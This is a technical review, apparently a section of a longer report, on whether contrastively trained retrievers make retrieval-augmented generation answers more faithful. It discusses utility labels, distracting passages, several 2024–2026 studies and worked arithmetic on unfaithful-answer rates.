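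Zhou and Chen argue that retrieval still has much room to improve. They ran ten existing retrievers on Natural Questions and gave the generator each one's top passage. At least one of the ten led to a correct answer for 77% of the questions, while the best single retriever did so for only 43%. They think the collection already contains most of the necessary knowledge.

The 77% partly reflects guessing, because the generator had ten attempts at each question. The right answer appeared in at least one of the ten passages for only 65.9% of the questions. So for at least about 12% of the questions, the generator gave an accepted answer that did not appear word for word in any of the passages.

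### Correct answers without supporting passages

R3's reward depends on whether the output contains the right answer, so a passage can be rewarded for prompting the model to recall the answer rather than for supplying it. In Zhou and Chen's example, the question is who sang "Buddy, Can You Spare a Dime?", and the retrieved passage names the lyricist and composer but no singer. The generator answered that Bing Crosby first performed the song, which counts as correct, although GPT-4 judged that the passage didn't answer the question.

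It appears common for generators to answer questions about public facts correctly even when the top passage doesn't contain the answer. With Contriever as the retriever on TriviaQA, the top passage contained the answer for 37.2% of the questions, but the generator answered 56.6% correctly.

Training on this reward can move a retriever away from passages that contain the answer. On TriviaQA, R3 raised the share of correct answers from 62.0% to 65.8%, while the share of top passages containing the answer fell from 56.1% to 53.9%. Before training, the generator therefore answered at least 5.9% of questions correctly when the top passage lacked the answer, and after training it did so for at least 11.9%. Because these are minimums, the actual share may have changed by a different amount. The figures also rely on matching words, which can count a passage that doesn't support the answer. For example,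 one passage about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* contains "1978", an accepted answer to when it was made, but only as the year of an award.

On multiple-choice questions, a correct answer is even weaker evidence that the passage supports it. Zhou and Chen took 1,000 training questions from ARC-Challenge and, for each one, gave the generator whichever of 100 passages made the correct option most probable. The generator's accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 58.1% when it was given the retriever's top choice. Some of those passages may explain the science, but others may only have made the model more likely to pick the right letter.

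A retriever can therefore raise accuracy without lowering the rate of unfaithful answers, and could even raise that rate too. R3's effect on the rate is unknown, because the experiments measured only whether answers were correct. Answering from memory is less of a problem when the answers are in private documents, since the generator can't have learned them in training. But it can still guess correctly, for example by answering that a return period is 14 days because that length is common.

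Zhou and Chen suggest using a judge model instead of matching words. A judge given only the answer would accept "two weeks" from the help page but still reward the buying guide, so it would also have to check whether the passage entails the answer. A developer could then use a passage as a positive only if it both supports the right answer and leads the generator to it, and as a negative only if it does neither.

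### Labels made for a different generator

A supporting passage contains the same evidence whichever model reads it, but a utility label depends on the generator that produced it. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how well such labels carry over to other generators. They define the utility of passage d for a model as:

utility = accuracy with d in the prompt − accuracy without any passage

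For a single question, accuracy is 1 if the output contains a right answer and 0 otherwise. A passage is useful only if its utility is 1, meaning the model was wrong without it and right with it. If the generator could already answer the laptop question from memory, R3 would count passage A as a positive, but here A would have a utility of 0. Subtracting the score without passages removes some of the credit a passage would get for answers the generator remembered, but a passage can still prompt a right answer that it doesn't contain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition measures correctness but not grounding.

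They collected 20 passages for each question and recorded which ones were useful to each of four models. Each model then answered using the passages that had been useful to itself or to one of the others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions for three of the models.

| Generator | All 20 passages | Passages marked by people | Own labels | Llama 3.1 8B's labels | Qwen3-8B's labels | Qwen3-14B's labels |
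|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 | – | 65.9 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 67.3 | 74.6 | 55.0 | – | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.7 | 71.6 | 76.8 | 60.9 | 66.8 | – |

Each model did best with its own labels and second best with the passages that people had marked as evidence. Qwen3-8B did worse with Llama's labels than with all 20 passages.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that different models find different passages useful, partly because some texts are easier for a particular model to process. Their evidence is that, among passages marked by people, those useful to a model had lower *perplexity* than the rest, meaning their wording was more predictable to that model.

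But the definition of a useful passage probably explains much of the drop. Llama answered 36.2% of the questions correctly without passages, so no passage could count as useful to it on those questions, and its lists for them were empty. Qwen3-8B presumably had to answer them from memory, although it could answer only 24.7% of all the questions that way. A model using its own labels doesn't have this problem, because its list is empty only when it can already answer the question or when none of the passages would have helped.

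The results on FEVER, where the model has to decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, support the same conclusion. Qwen3-8B scored 97.1% with its own labels and 36.0% with Llama's. The second score is worse than guessing between the two verdicts, and differences in readability seem unlikely to cause such a large drop.

In another test, each model read all 20 passages and selected those it judged useful, without seeing the right answer. The models' preferences were much more alike in this test. Llama scored 59.0% on Natural Questions with its own selection and between 59.8% and 60.2% with the three Qwen models' selections. Labels of this kind would probably suit a retriever that has to serve several generators, but using them lost most of the benefit of knowing which passages had helped.

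### Replacing the generator

A trained retriever always returns passages, even for questions that the labelling model could answer from memory, so its training may carry over to other generators better than the labels do. Zhou and Chen tested this by keeping the retriever they had trained with Llama 3 8B and changing the generator. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the original retriever.

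| Generator | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (used in training) | +5.6 | +3.8 | +8.0 | +6.0 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +3.6 | +0.4 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | +2.5 | +1.0 | +1.6 | −2.9 | +0.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −0.6 |

On the three sets of factual questions, the new generators kept part of the gain in eight of nine cases. On PubHealth, all three did worse than with the original retriever. The loss developed gradually. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 67.1% on PubHealth a quarter of the way through the second half of training and 65.2% at the end, while the score of the generator used in training rose from 67.7% to 69.5% over the same period.

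Zhou and Chen take this as a sign that R3 can adapt to a particular system, and a reason to train a retriever for each one. But it is also a warning about faithfulness, because passages with better evidence about a health claim should help other models too. If they help only one, the retriever may have learned which passages push that model towards the right verdict, regardless of the evidence they contain.

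Utility labels transferred better in a study of rerankers. *LURE-RAG* (Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis, 2026) had Phi-3-mini answer questions from one passage at a time and scored each answer against the correct answer. It used these scores to train a light reranker that chooses five of the ten passages found by a first search. The reranker uses LambdaMART, which combines many small decision trees. Training corrects pairs of passages ranked in the wrong order and gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list. UR-RAG, a heavier version, replaces the trees with a neural encoder. The table gives accuracy in percent with BM25 keyword search as the first step.

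| Test set | Generator | BM25 order | LURE-RAG | UR-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Phi-3-mini (source of the labels) | 26.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 28.9 | 30.0 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 14B | 35.5 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| TriviaQA | Phi-3-mini (source of the labels) | 34.9 | 35.7 | 36.8 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 28.4 | 29.7 | 31.1 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 14B | 39.8 | 40.6 | 41.9 |

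The gains are small, but about as large for Qwen as for the model that supplied the labels. LURE-RAG may transfer well because it can learn little about any particular generator. Its 14 inputs are figures such as passage length, word rarity and the BM25 score, which had the most influence. These inputs would hardly help it distinguish the current returns policy from the outdated one. UR-RAG processes the text itself and still improved results for all three generators, so its transfer needs another explanation. Both test sets contain factual questions, and R3's training also mostly carried over on questions of that kind.

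A team that replaces its generator should therefore compare the trained retriever with the original before keeping it. For factual questions, the trained retriever will probably still be better, though by less than before. For tasks that end in a verdict or a choice between options, it may be worse, and the team would need to relabel passages for utility with the new generator and retrain. Support labels remain valid after the change, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, passages marked by people worked better than another model's utility labels for every generator in the table.

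## Whether a better-trained retriever gives more faithful answers

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained only the retriever and reported the rate of unfaithful answers before and after, although an earlier or lesser-known one may exist. CERA's gains were only in retrieval. The Contrastive Fact-Checking Reranker and R3 raised the share of correct verdicts or answers. Hindsight made replies overlap more with their passages, but it also trained the generator.

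The evidence therefore comes from studies that trained a retriever and measured something close to faithfulness, and from studies that lowered the rate of unfaithful answers by changing something else.

### More supporting passages and more correct answers

Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) come closest to such a before-and-after comparison in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They built four RAG systems by combining two small encoders, MiniLM and MPNet, with two generators, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. Each system fetched five passages from a Wikipedia index of 29.9 million. In one experiment they trained only the question encoder and left the generator and the stored passage vectors unchanged. The loss used in-batch negatives with a batch size of 8, so each question had only seven negative passages.

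They tested the systems on HotpotQA and on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to an accepted one. The table gives averages over the four systems.

| Trained part | Recall@5 (HotpotQA / PopQA) | Exact match (HotpotQA / PopQA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 / 17.4 | 10.3 / 12.6 |
| Retriever | 21.4 / 30.8 | 11.1 / 18.2 |
| Generator | 19.1 / 17.4 | 28.4 / 32.1 |
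| Retriever and generator, separately | 21.4 / 30.8 | 29.3 / 40.6 |
| Generator, then retriever using the generator's predictions | 25.1 / 33.3 | 30.0 / 41.0 |

Training the retriever alone improved both retrieval and answers, but each extra point of recall brought less than half a point of exact match. The last two rows, which both combine a trained generator with a trained retriever, suggest that the gain can be even smaller. Recall was 3.7 points higher on HotpotQA and 2.5 points higher on PopQA in the last row than in the row above it, but exact match rose by only 0.7 and 0.4 points.

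The generator also affected how much retriever training helped. With MPNet on PopQA, recall rose from 16.9% to 33.1% with either generator, but exact match rose by 9.1 points for Llama and 3.8 for Mistral. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because exact match gives no credit for a right answer inside a longer sentence. Training Mistral itself on HotpotQA raised its score from about 5% to about 27% on the same passages, and it probably learned to answer in the expected form as well as to read the passages better.

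These results make it plausible that unfaithful answers fell on PopQA, where the generator received much more of the evidence, but they don't measure faithfulness. The generator may produce a matching answer from memory, or a wrong one by faithfully repeating a wrong passage. After retriever training, 81.8% of the PopQA answers still didn't match, and exact match doesn't distinguish abstentions from inventions among them. Lawton and colleagues also chose their learning rates using the same validation questions on which they report results, which probably inflates the scores of all the trained versions a little.

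Other experiments showed less benefit when the evidence was harder to recognise. *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) paired original and fine-tuned retrievers and rerankers with three generators of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Reranking improved retrieval only marginally, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning alone was insufficient.

Keeping the evidence in the prompt doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *When Rerankers Work Together* (2026) compares ways of choosing sentences from long texts in which the evidence shares no wording with the question. Llama's accuracy was 21.84% with a two-stage selection and 26.55% with the first stage alone, but Gemma's was 31.72% with the same two stages. The share of evidence that survived selection left much of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

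### Better rankings and worse answers about AI policy

Mathur and colleagues trained a retriever contrastively and found that the answers got slightly worse. Their documents came from AGORA, an archive of 947 laws, standards and other texts on AI policy, which was divided into 7,893 passages. A language model wrote practice questions, and the researchers labelled the top 20 passages that the original ColBERTv2 returned for each one. Only 127 questions remained after this process, but pairing every good passage with every bad one gave 8,339 training examples.

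They used two generators, the ordinary Mistral 7B Instruct and the same model after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour whichever of two answers people preferred. For this training, people compared pairs of answers to 2,000 questions.

Contrastive training with mined negatives raised the retriever's mean reciprocal rank from 0.642 to 0.748. The researchers then tested whole systems on 300 questions based on factual statements from the AI Policy Corner, a blog of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

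| Retriever | Generator | Accuracy | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mistral | 0.581 | 0.733 |
| Original | Mistral | 0.605 | 0.746 |
| Trained | Mistral | 0.580 | 0.744 |
| Original | Preference-tuned Mistral | 0.601 | 0.747 |
| Trained | Preference-tuned Mistral | 0.559 | 0.700 |
| None | GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | 0.744 |

Accuracy fell by 2.5 points with the ordinary generator and by 4.2 points with the preference-tuned one. The original retriever had improved on Mistral's unaided answers by only 2.4 points, so the training removed the entire benefit of retrieval. The drops could still be due to chance, because an accuracy of about 0.6 on 300 questions would have a margin of error of 5.5 points either way if each answer were scored as right or wrong. Comparing both retrievers on the same questions may narrow that margin, but Mathur and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

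Better rankings may not have helped because the system gives its generator the top 20 passages, and Recall@20 fell from 0.585 to 0.484 with mined negatives. Part of this fall may be an artefact of how the researchers built the retrieval test. They labelled the top 50 passages returned by the original ColBERTv2, so a relevant passage that only a trained version found would have no label. They acknowledge that this favours the original. However, the accuracy scores, which don't depend on these labels, also fell.

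The study also reports a rise in faithfulness from 0.78 to 0.80, but this is the difference between the ordinary generator and the preference-tuned one, measured on a separate set of 208 questions. The study does not compare faithfulness between the original retriever and a trained one. The two-point gain is weak evidence even for the preference tuning, because the judge was Mistral 7B Instruct, the model that both generators came from.

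#### Missing documents and wrong countries

According to Mathur and colleagues, stronger retrieval sometimes led to more confident hallucinations when the archive lacked the relevant document. One question was which section of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, a US defence law, creates or allows AI research institutes. The archive didn't contain that Act, so the retriever returned earlier years' Acts. An answer that describes those Acts and gives their dates is faithful, though not very helpful. The ordinary generator sometimes presented their contents as part of the 2026 Act, which no passage supports. The preference-tuned generator didn't make this mistake.

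Another question was about the public sector's role in speeding up AI adoption in South Korea. The archive had nothing on the subject, and the retriever returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia. The generator used them to answer as if they described South Korea. In similar cases, its answers included a note that the passages didn't fit and the names of the countries they came from, so the same retrieval failure could lead to either a faithful or an unfaithful answer.

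The trained retrievers made mistakes even when the archive covered the subject. For a question about Virginia, the version trained on mined negatives ranked a bill from West Virginia sixth. For a request for organisations "other than major governmental bodies", the version trained on labelled negatives returned three passages from a US executive order. Training reduced confusion between authorities overall, but the encoder still didn't handle exclusions reliably.

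These examples show how a good ranking can produce a bad answer, but Mathur and colleagues didn't count such answers separately for each retriever, so the experiment doesn't establish whether contrastive training made them more common. The experiment was also small, with 50 questions for testing retrieval, one archive and a generator of 7 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 scored far higher without any documents, and a stronger generator might have made better use of the new ranking or been less easily misled by it. Some of the 300 questions also concerned policies missing from the archive, which a retriever can't find however well it is trained.

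### Training, choosing and filtering by support

Perhaps the policy study failed because its labels recorded relevance to the question instead of support for an answer. Ghosh and colleagues tested support more directly by having Gemma 3 27B split each passage into claims and GPT-4.1 grade the passage from 0 to 3 based on those claims. A grade of 2 or 3 means the passage supports an answer, and a grade of 1 means its evidence is partial or insufficient.

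They used these grades to train a small cross-encoder, which is a reranker, not a retriever. One version gave equal weight to bad passages graded 0 and 1. Another gave passages graded 1 one-and-a-half times the weight, because they are near misses. A control version used the same number of bad passages, taken from similar positions in a keyword search, but ignored the grades. The table shows the difference in nDCG@10 from the control, with 95% intervals for the equally weighted version.

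| Collection | Questions | Equal weights | Near misses weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine and nutrition) | 87 | +0.0027 (−0.0050 to +0.0108) | +0.0030 |
| TREC-COVID (research on Covid-19) | 50 | +0.0021 (−0.0059 to +0.0098) | −0.0035 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 188 | +0.0072 (−0.0026 to +0.0185) | +0.0069 |

All six intervals include zero. The experiment is a fair test of whether support grades help to choose bad passages when data are scarce, and the intervals rule out a large gain in that setting, but it tests evidence-based training in general only weakly. The researchers held out a fifth of the questions each time, so no TREC-COVID model learned from more than 40 questions. They also started from a reranker already trained on MS MARCO, which a few dozen new questions would hardly change. And they varied only the bad passages, so the comparison provides little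 evidence on whether it helps to choose good passages by support.

#### Choosing a retriever by support

Support grades can also help a developer choose between existing retrievers. Ghosh and colleagues took 11 systems submitted to TREC RAG 2025, a public evaluation of RAG systems, and had Gemma 3 27B answer 18 topics from each system's passages. They used some topics to choose the best retriever by either relevance or support, then measured Gemma's answers from that retriever's passages on the other topics. Choosing by relevance usually led to a different retriever than choosing by support.

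The main prompt instructed the generator to use only the passages, cite every statement and point out any requested information that the passages didn't support. A second prompt added instructions to cover more distinct facts and represent disagreements between passages. Answer quality was the share of vital facts that an answer covered completely, as judged by one of two models.

| Prompt | Judge | Change when choosing by support (95% interval) |
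|---|---|---|
| Main | Qwen3-30B | −0.0065 (−0.0617 to +0.0497) |
| Main | Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0018 (−0.0235 to +0.0260) |
| Broader coverage | Qwen3-30B | +0.0583 (+0.0202 to +0.1069) |
| Broader coverage | Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0324 (+0.0072 to +0.0588) |

Both judges' scores showed an improvement with the broader prompt but not with the main prompt. A generator may make better use of extra evidence when it has to cover more facts, but the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the difference. The researchers had selected the main prompt on four other topics before the analysis, so their principal result is the absence of a gain under that prompt. However, with only 18 topics, Qwen's interval for the main prompt still includes a gain of nearly five points.

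Retrieval scores also predicted answer quality poorly. The researchers fitted 60 linear models to predict quality on a new topic from relevance scores, support scores or both, and all of them did worse than predicting the average.

#### Filtering the passages

In their most direct test, Ghosh and colleagues kept the same retriever but removed passages that GPT-4.1 had graded below 2 from prompts of up to 20 passages, and replaced them with supporting passages from further down the list. For comparison, they made 20 random changes of the same size to each prompt, matching the removed passages as far as possible on relevance grade, rank and length.

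By Qwen's grading, filtering raised the share of vital facts covered by 0.0289 (interval 0.0051 to 0.0518). By Claude's grading of the same answers, the change was −0.0003 (interval −0.0162 to +0.0173). The two judges' scores showed the same direction of effect for only 8 of the 18 topics. Scores from Mulakkayala and colleagues' judges had differed in a similar way on how much repairing an answer helped.

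Two people checked a sample of the passages without knowing which ones the filter had kept. Of the 15 passages that the filter kept and a random change removed, 14 contained evidence. Of the 15 that the filter removed and the random change kept, 11 or 12 contained evidence, depending on the annotator. The filter favoured passages with evidence but also discarded many of them, so the two sets of prompts differed only slightly in the evidence they contained. A difference this small would probably have only a small effect on the answers.

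Even a clear gain in coverage of vital facts would not have shown that the answers were more faithful, because an answer that covers every vital fact and adds an invented one still gets full marks. The study's measure of whether citations support the answer is closer to a measure of faithfulness, and Qwen's ratings showed no reliable improvement on it.

### Lower rates without contrastive training

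Some systems have greatly reduced unsupported answers, and their designs help show what retriever training might or might not achieve. *TRACE* (2026) describes an assistant that recommends public services from a directory. Its developers organised the directory into increasingly structured versions of a knowledge graph, which records facts and the relations between them. The average share of recommendations from outside the directory fell from 10.54% to 2.12% across several generators, and the share of user constraints the answers met rose from 64.15% to 88.48%.

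That is good evidence that better retrieval can reduce one kind of unfaithful answer without any change to the generators. But the retriever improved because of more structured data, not contrastive training. The developers attribute the fall in these answers to restricting the generator to verified candidates that met explicit conditions. An ordinary retriever returns the closest passages even if none of them meets the customer's conditions.

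*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports another reduction. Its system has a planner that rewrites the question, a selector that picks passages and a generator that writes the answer. All three run on the same frozen language model, and training changes only a small set of added weights for each.

The three components share one reward:

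reward = F1 − 0.08 × H

F1 measures the word overlap between the answer and the known correct answer. H is a risk score between 0 and 1. A small network called the critic computes it from the generator's internal activations as the generator processes the answer. The critic was trained on TruthfulQA, which pairs truthful answers with false ones. An answer with an F1 of 0.80 and a risk of 0.50 gets a reward of 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76.

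The researchers measured the unfaithful answer rate on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. MMOA-RAG, their strongest baseline, also trains several components together but rewards them only for F1.

| System | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned generator, no passages | 76.35% | 74.62% | 73.81% |
| Fine-tuned generator, with passages | 53.06% | 51.62% | 52.37% |
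| MMOA-RAG | 31.98% | 30.27% | 31.03% |
| Planner, selector and generator with the risk score | 21.24% | 24.65% | 27.69% |

The rate was 10.74, 5.62 and 3.34 points lower than with MMOA-RAG. None of this reduction came from training a retriever, because every system received the same pool of passages for each question and the planner couldn't start a new search. The selector is the closest component to a retriever, since it decides which passages the generator reads.

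It is unclear how much the selector contributed. With Qwen3-8B, leaving the selector out of the reinforcement learning lowered a combined measure of recall and accuracy by 1.23 points, while leaving out the generator lowered it by 4.23. This suggests that the generator mattered more, but Jia and colleagues don't report the unfaithful answer rate for these partial versions. When Qwen2.5-7B was used as a second judge, the full system's rate was 21.11% with Qwen3-8B and 24.12% with Llama 2. They don't report that judge's scores for MMOA-RAG, so the size of the reduction is based only on GPT-4o-mini's scores.

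The risk score may also discourage proper abstention. In one example, the selected passages gave no cause of death for the wife of a Russian grand duke. The generator's answer was that the cause was "not mentioned", which is a proper abstention under the definition used here, but the critic gave it a high risk score. A system that often received such penalties could learn to guess instead.

### How retrieval can improve while the rate stays the same

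A simple decomposition makes the mixed results less puzzling. Let p be the share of questions for which the retriever finds a supporting passage:

unfaithful answer rate = p × rate with support + (1 − p) × rate without support

The figures below are invented, based on the assumptions that 5% of answers are unfaithful when the prompt contains support and that training raises p from 60% to 75%.

| Retriever | Support found | Unfaithful with support | Unfaithful without support | Overall rate |
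|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 5% | 40% | 19% |
| After training, same risk in failures | 75% | 5% | 40% | 13.75% |
| After training, more misleading failures | 75% | 5% | 60% | 18.75% |

Before training, the overall rate of unfaithful answers is 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 40% = 19%. If training only reduces the number of retrieval failures, the rate drops to 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 40% = 13.75%. But if the passages fetched in the remaining failures become more convincing and mislead the generator 60% of the time, the rate is 3.75% + 15% = 18.75%, and almost all of the benefit is lost. If they mislead it more than 61% of the time, the trained retriever gives more unfaithful answers than the old one.

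The policy study's missing documents suggest how this could happen. If the shop had deleted its returns policies, a weak retriever might fetch a passage on garden furniture for the laptop question, and the generator would probably abstain. A better retriever would fetch the warranty, and the generator might treat it as the returns policy and answer from it.

The same 18.75% can also arise without any passage becoming more convincing. Suppose that before training, 40 of 100 questions lack support and 16 of those 40 get unfaithful answers. Training then finds support for 15 of the 40, but the generator had already abstained on 14 of these. The other 25 questions keep their old passages and their 15 unfaithful answers, so the rate among failures rises from 40% to 60%. Customers now get answers where they previously got none, but the training has removed only one unfaithful answer. An overall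 average can't distinguish the two explanations, so researchers would have to compare the same failed questions before and after training.

#### When failures are not the main source of unfaithful answers

In the invented example, failed retrieval is much riskier than successful retrieval, but this isn't true of every generator. *VisRAG2.0* (2025) examines a system that answers from images of documents. Before its developers trained it, the model mostly abstained when retrieval failed. When retrieval succeeded, it answered 35.04% of the queries incorrectly and 24.32% correctly. Incorrect answers aren't always unfaithful, but if most of these were, a better retriever would have raised the rate of unfaithful answers by leading the model to answer more often.

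With other generators, faithfulness has little room to improve in either case. Levy and colleagues recorded average faithfulness above 0.96 in all six pipeline configurations for which they kept logs, each tested on 76 questions. GPT-5.1 both generated and judged the answers. They note that separating each component's effect on hallucination would have needed a different experiment. The strict prompt in the biomedical comparison may likewise have hidden any effect of retrieval.

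A generator may be unreliable even with good passages. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) tested a model that writes chest X-ray reports using retrieved reports from other patients. On 100 X-rays, its hallucination rate was 32% without retrieval, 80% with relevant reports and 98% with mismatched ones. The generated report shared at least one finding with the retrieved reports in 91% of cases when they were relevant, and in all cases when they were mismatched.

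These hallucinations are findings that the patient's own report doesn't support, so many were presumably copied faithfully from another patient's report. Relevant retrieval also doubled the clinical accuracy score, from 0.201 to 0.402. Correct and incorrect findings increased together, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that there are fewer hallucinations.

If retriever training doesn't change the hallucination rates with and without supporting passages, the gap between those rates limits how much the training can reduce hallucination. In the X-ray study, the gap between relevant and mismatched reports was 18 points, so raising retrieval success by 15 points would lower the hallucination rate by 0.15 × 18 = 2.7 points. For Jia and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, the gap between having passages and having none was 23.3 points, so the same improvement in retrieval would lower the rate by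 3.5 points. The second estimate is only a rough guide, because a generator with no passages may behave differently from one with bad passages.

Effects of this size are hard to detect. Even the 5.25-point fall in the invented example, from 19% to 13.75%, would be smaller than its margin of error of 5.9 points if each retriever answered a separate set of 300 questions. For a fall of 3.5 points at the rates Qwen3-8B produced, each retriever would need about 1,500 questions to bring the margin down to 3.5 points. Giving both retrievers the same questions would usually reduce that number, but the 18 topics and 50 retrieval questions in the studies above would still be far too few.

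## When retrieved passages are on topic but lack the answer

For the laptop question, the warranty (passage B) is more harmful than a passage about garden furniture because it contains a length of time, which is what the customer asked for. A generator can wrongly give "24 months" as the return period, while the furniture passage contains no length of time to misuse.

A passage that is on topic but lacks the answer can mislead a model even when the right passage is also in the prompt. *The Distracting Effect* gives the example of a question about when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. One passage had the right answer, April 2005, and another mentioned that a later version aired there on 29 September 2007. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, received both passages and answered with the later date.

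### One distracting passage beside the right one

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, measured this harm on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. They gave each generator the passage known to contain the answer, plus either distracting passages (the highest-ranked results without the answer) or random Wikipedia passages. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly when the passage containing the answer came last, next to the question.

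| Passages added | Distracting | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 56.1 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

A single distracting passage lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. The drop of up to 25% that the paper reports is relative to the original accuracy.

Adding one random passage also lowered accuracy somewhat, but accuracy recovered as the researchers added more. When the right passage came first, far from the question, four random passages lowered accuracy to 31.1%, while four distracting ones lowered it to 27.5%.

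Contrastive training with hard negatives did not remove the problem. Cuconasu and colleagues replaced their retriever, Contriever, with ADORE, a retriever trained on hard negatives that changed during training. With one distracting passage from ADORE, Llama 2's accuracy was 40.7%, slightly lower than with one from Contriever. But the researchers always put the right passage in the prompt themselves and added only passages that lacked the answer. The test therefore shows that ADORE's distracting passages were at least as harmful as Contriever's, but it doesn't measure how often either retriever returned them.

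### Scoring how distracting a passage is

*The Distracting Effect* proposes a score for this harm. The generator receives the question and one passage, with an instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The score is:

distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

The software reads the probability from the first token of the reply, so the generator doesn't have to write anything. Passages that score above 0.8 are hard distractors, and those below 0.2 are weak ones. The researchers exclude passages that contain the right answer or, according to a separate model, imply it.

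Suppose the generator, given the warranty, assigns "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.15. The warranty's score is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, which makes it a hard distractor. If the generator assigns "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.97 for the furniture passage, that passage's score is 0.03.

The score doesn't depend on which answer the generator would give. "24 months", misread from the warranty, counts the same as "14 days", guessed from memory. This is reasonable for measuring faithfulness, because the passages support neither answer. But passage C, the outdated policy, would also score close to 1, even though a generator that answers "30 days" from it is following the instruction. A high score can therefore mean that the generator invented an answer or that it faithfully repeated a wrong one.

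A passage that contains the kind of detail a question asks for doesn't always mislead a generator. For a question about which film features Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again", one passage named films that used two of his other songs. The passage scored below 0.04 with six of the seven generators. The warranty links "24 months" to repairs as clearly as that passage links the films to the other songs, so its real score could be much lower than 0.85.

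#### Written and retrieved distractors

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write distracting passages of four kinds. The laptop examples here are invented.

| Kind | Laptop example |
|---|---|
| Related topic | "The shop repairs laptops free of charge for 24 months." |
| Hypothetical | "If the shop rented out laptops, customers would have 60 days to return them." |
| Negation | "It is a myth that customers have 90 days to return a laptop." |
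| Modal statement | "Customers may have 45 days to return a laptop, but this is not certain." |

Modal statements were the most distracting on average, and related-topic passages, the kind closest to the warranty, were the least. But distractors from ordinary search scored much higher than related-topic passages, probably because search picks the most convincing passages from a large collection. The warranty would also reach the prompt through search, so the low scores for related-topic passages are not very reassuring.

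Among passages that lacked the answer, those ranked near the top were more distracting than those lower down. Adding a reranker raised the average distraction score of such passages in the top five. This agrees with earlier work in which stronger retrievers returned more distracting mistakes, and makes it more plausible that retriever training could make the remaining mistakes more misleading. However, the average covers only passages that lack the answer, so a better retriever or reranker can still improve answers overall by returning fewer of them.

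### Newer generators

*The Distracting Effect* repeated the test on models from 2024, again with one added passage. For five of the seven models, the table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with only the right passage, and how many points each kind of distractor lowered it by.

| Generator | Accuracy with the right passage only | Loss from a weak distractor | Loss from a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
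| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Across all seven, a hard distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points. These losses are smaller than Llama 2's, but the method for choosing distractors differed between the tests.

In longer prompts, a small share of hard distractors can cause much of the loss in accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied this share for Llama-3.2-1B. In prompts of about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on Natural Questions was 68.5% when all the distractors were easy, 58.5% when 1% were hard, 38.0% when 10% were hard and 26.0% when 80% were hard. In prompts half as long, making 10% of the distractors hard lowered accuracy by only 6 points.

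More reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested models at high reasoning effort, with and without extra steps that reranked or filtered the documents. No method matched the models' accuracy when they were given only the right evidence. Some of the added documents were outdated or fabricated, so the result isn't only about on-topic passages that lack the answer.

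PFaithBench comes closer to the warranty case, because its insufficient contexts are near copies of sufficient ones without the key information. Zhang and colleagues ran 12 Qwen models on it with reasoning switched on and off. When the context was insufficient, 10 of the 12 answered more often with reasoning on than with it off. Qwen3.6-27B's answer rate rose from 27.9% to 56.6%. The researchers suggest that models in general answer too readily because reinforcement learning often rewards right answers and treats abstention as a mistake.

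### Distraction scores as a source of hard negatives

A developer could use the distracting effect to choose hard negatives for the retriever, so that training concentrates on the passages most likely to produce invented answers. For each training question, the developer would fetch the top results, remove the supporting passages, have the generator score the rest, and keep those above 0.8 as hard negatives. The warranty might qualify, but a laptop buying guide that rarely misleads the generator would not, even if the retriever ranked both highly. *The Distracting Effect* doesn't test this, since it uses its distracting passages to train generators.

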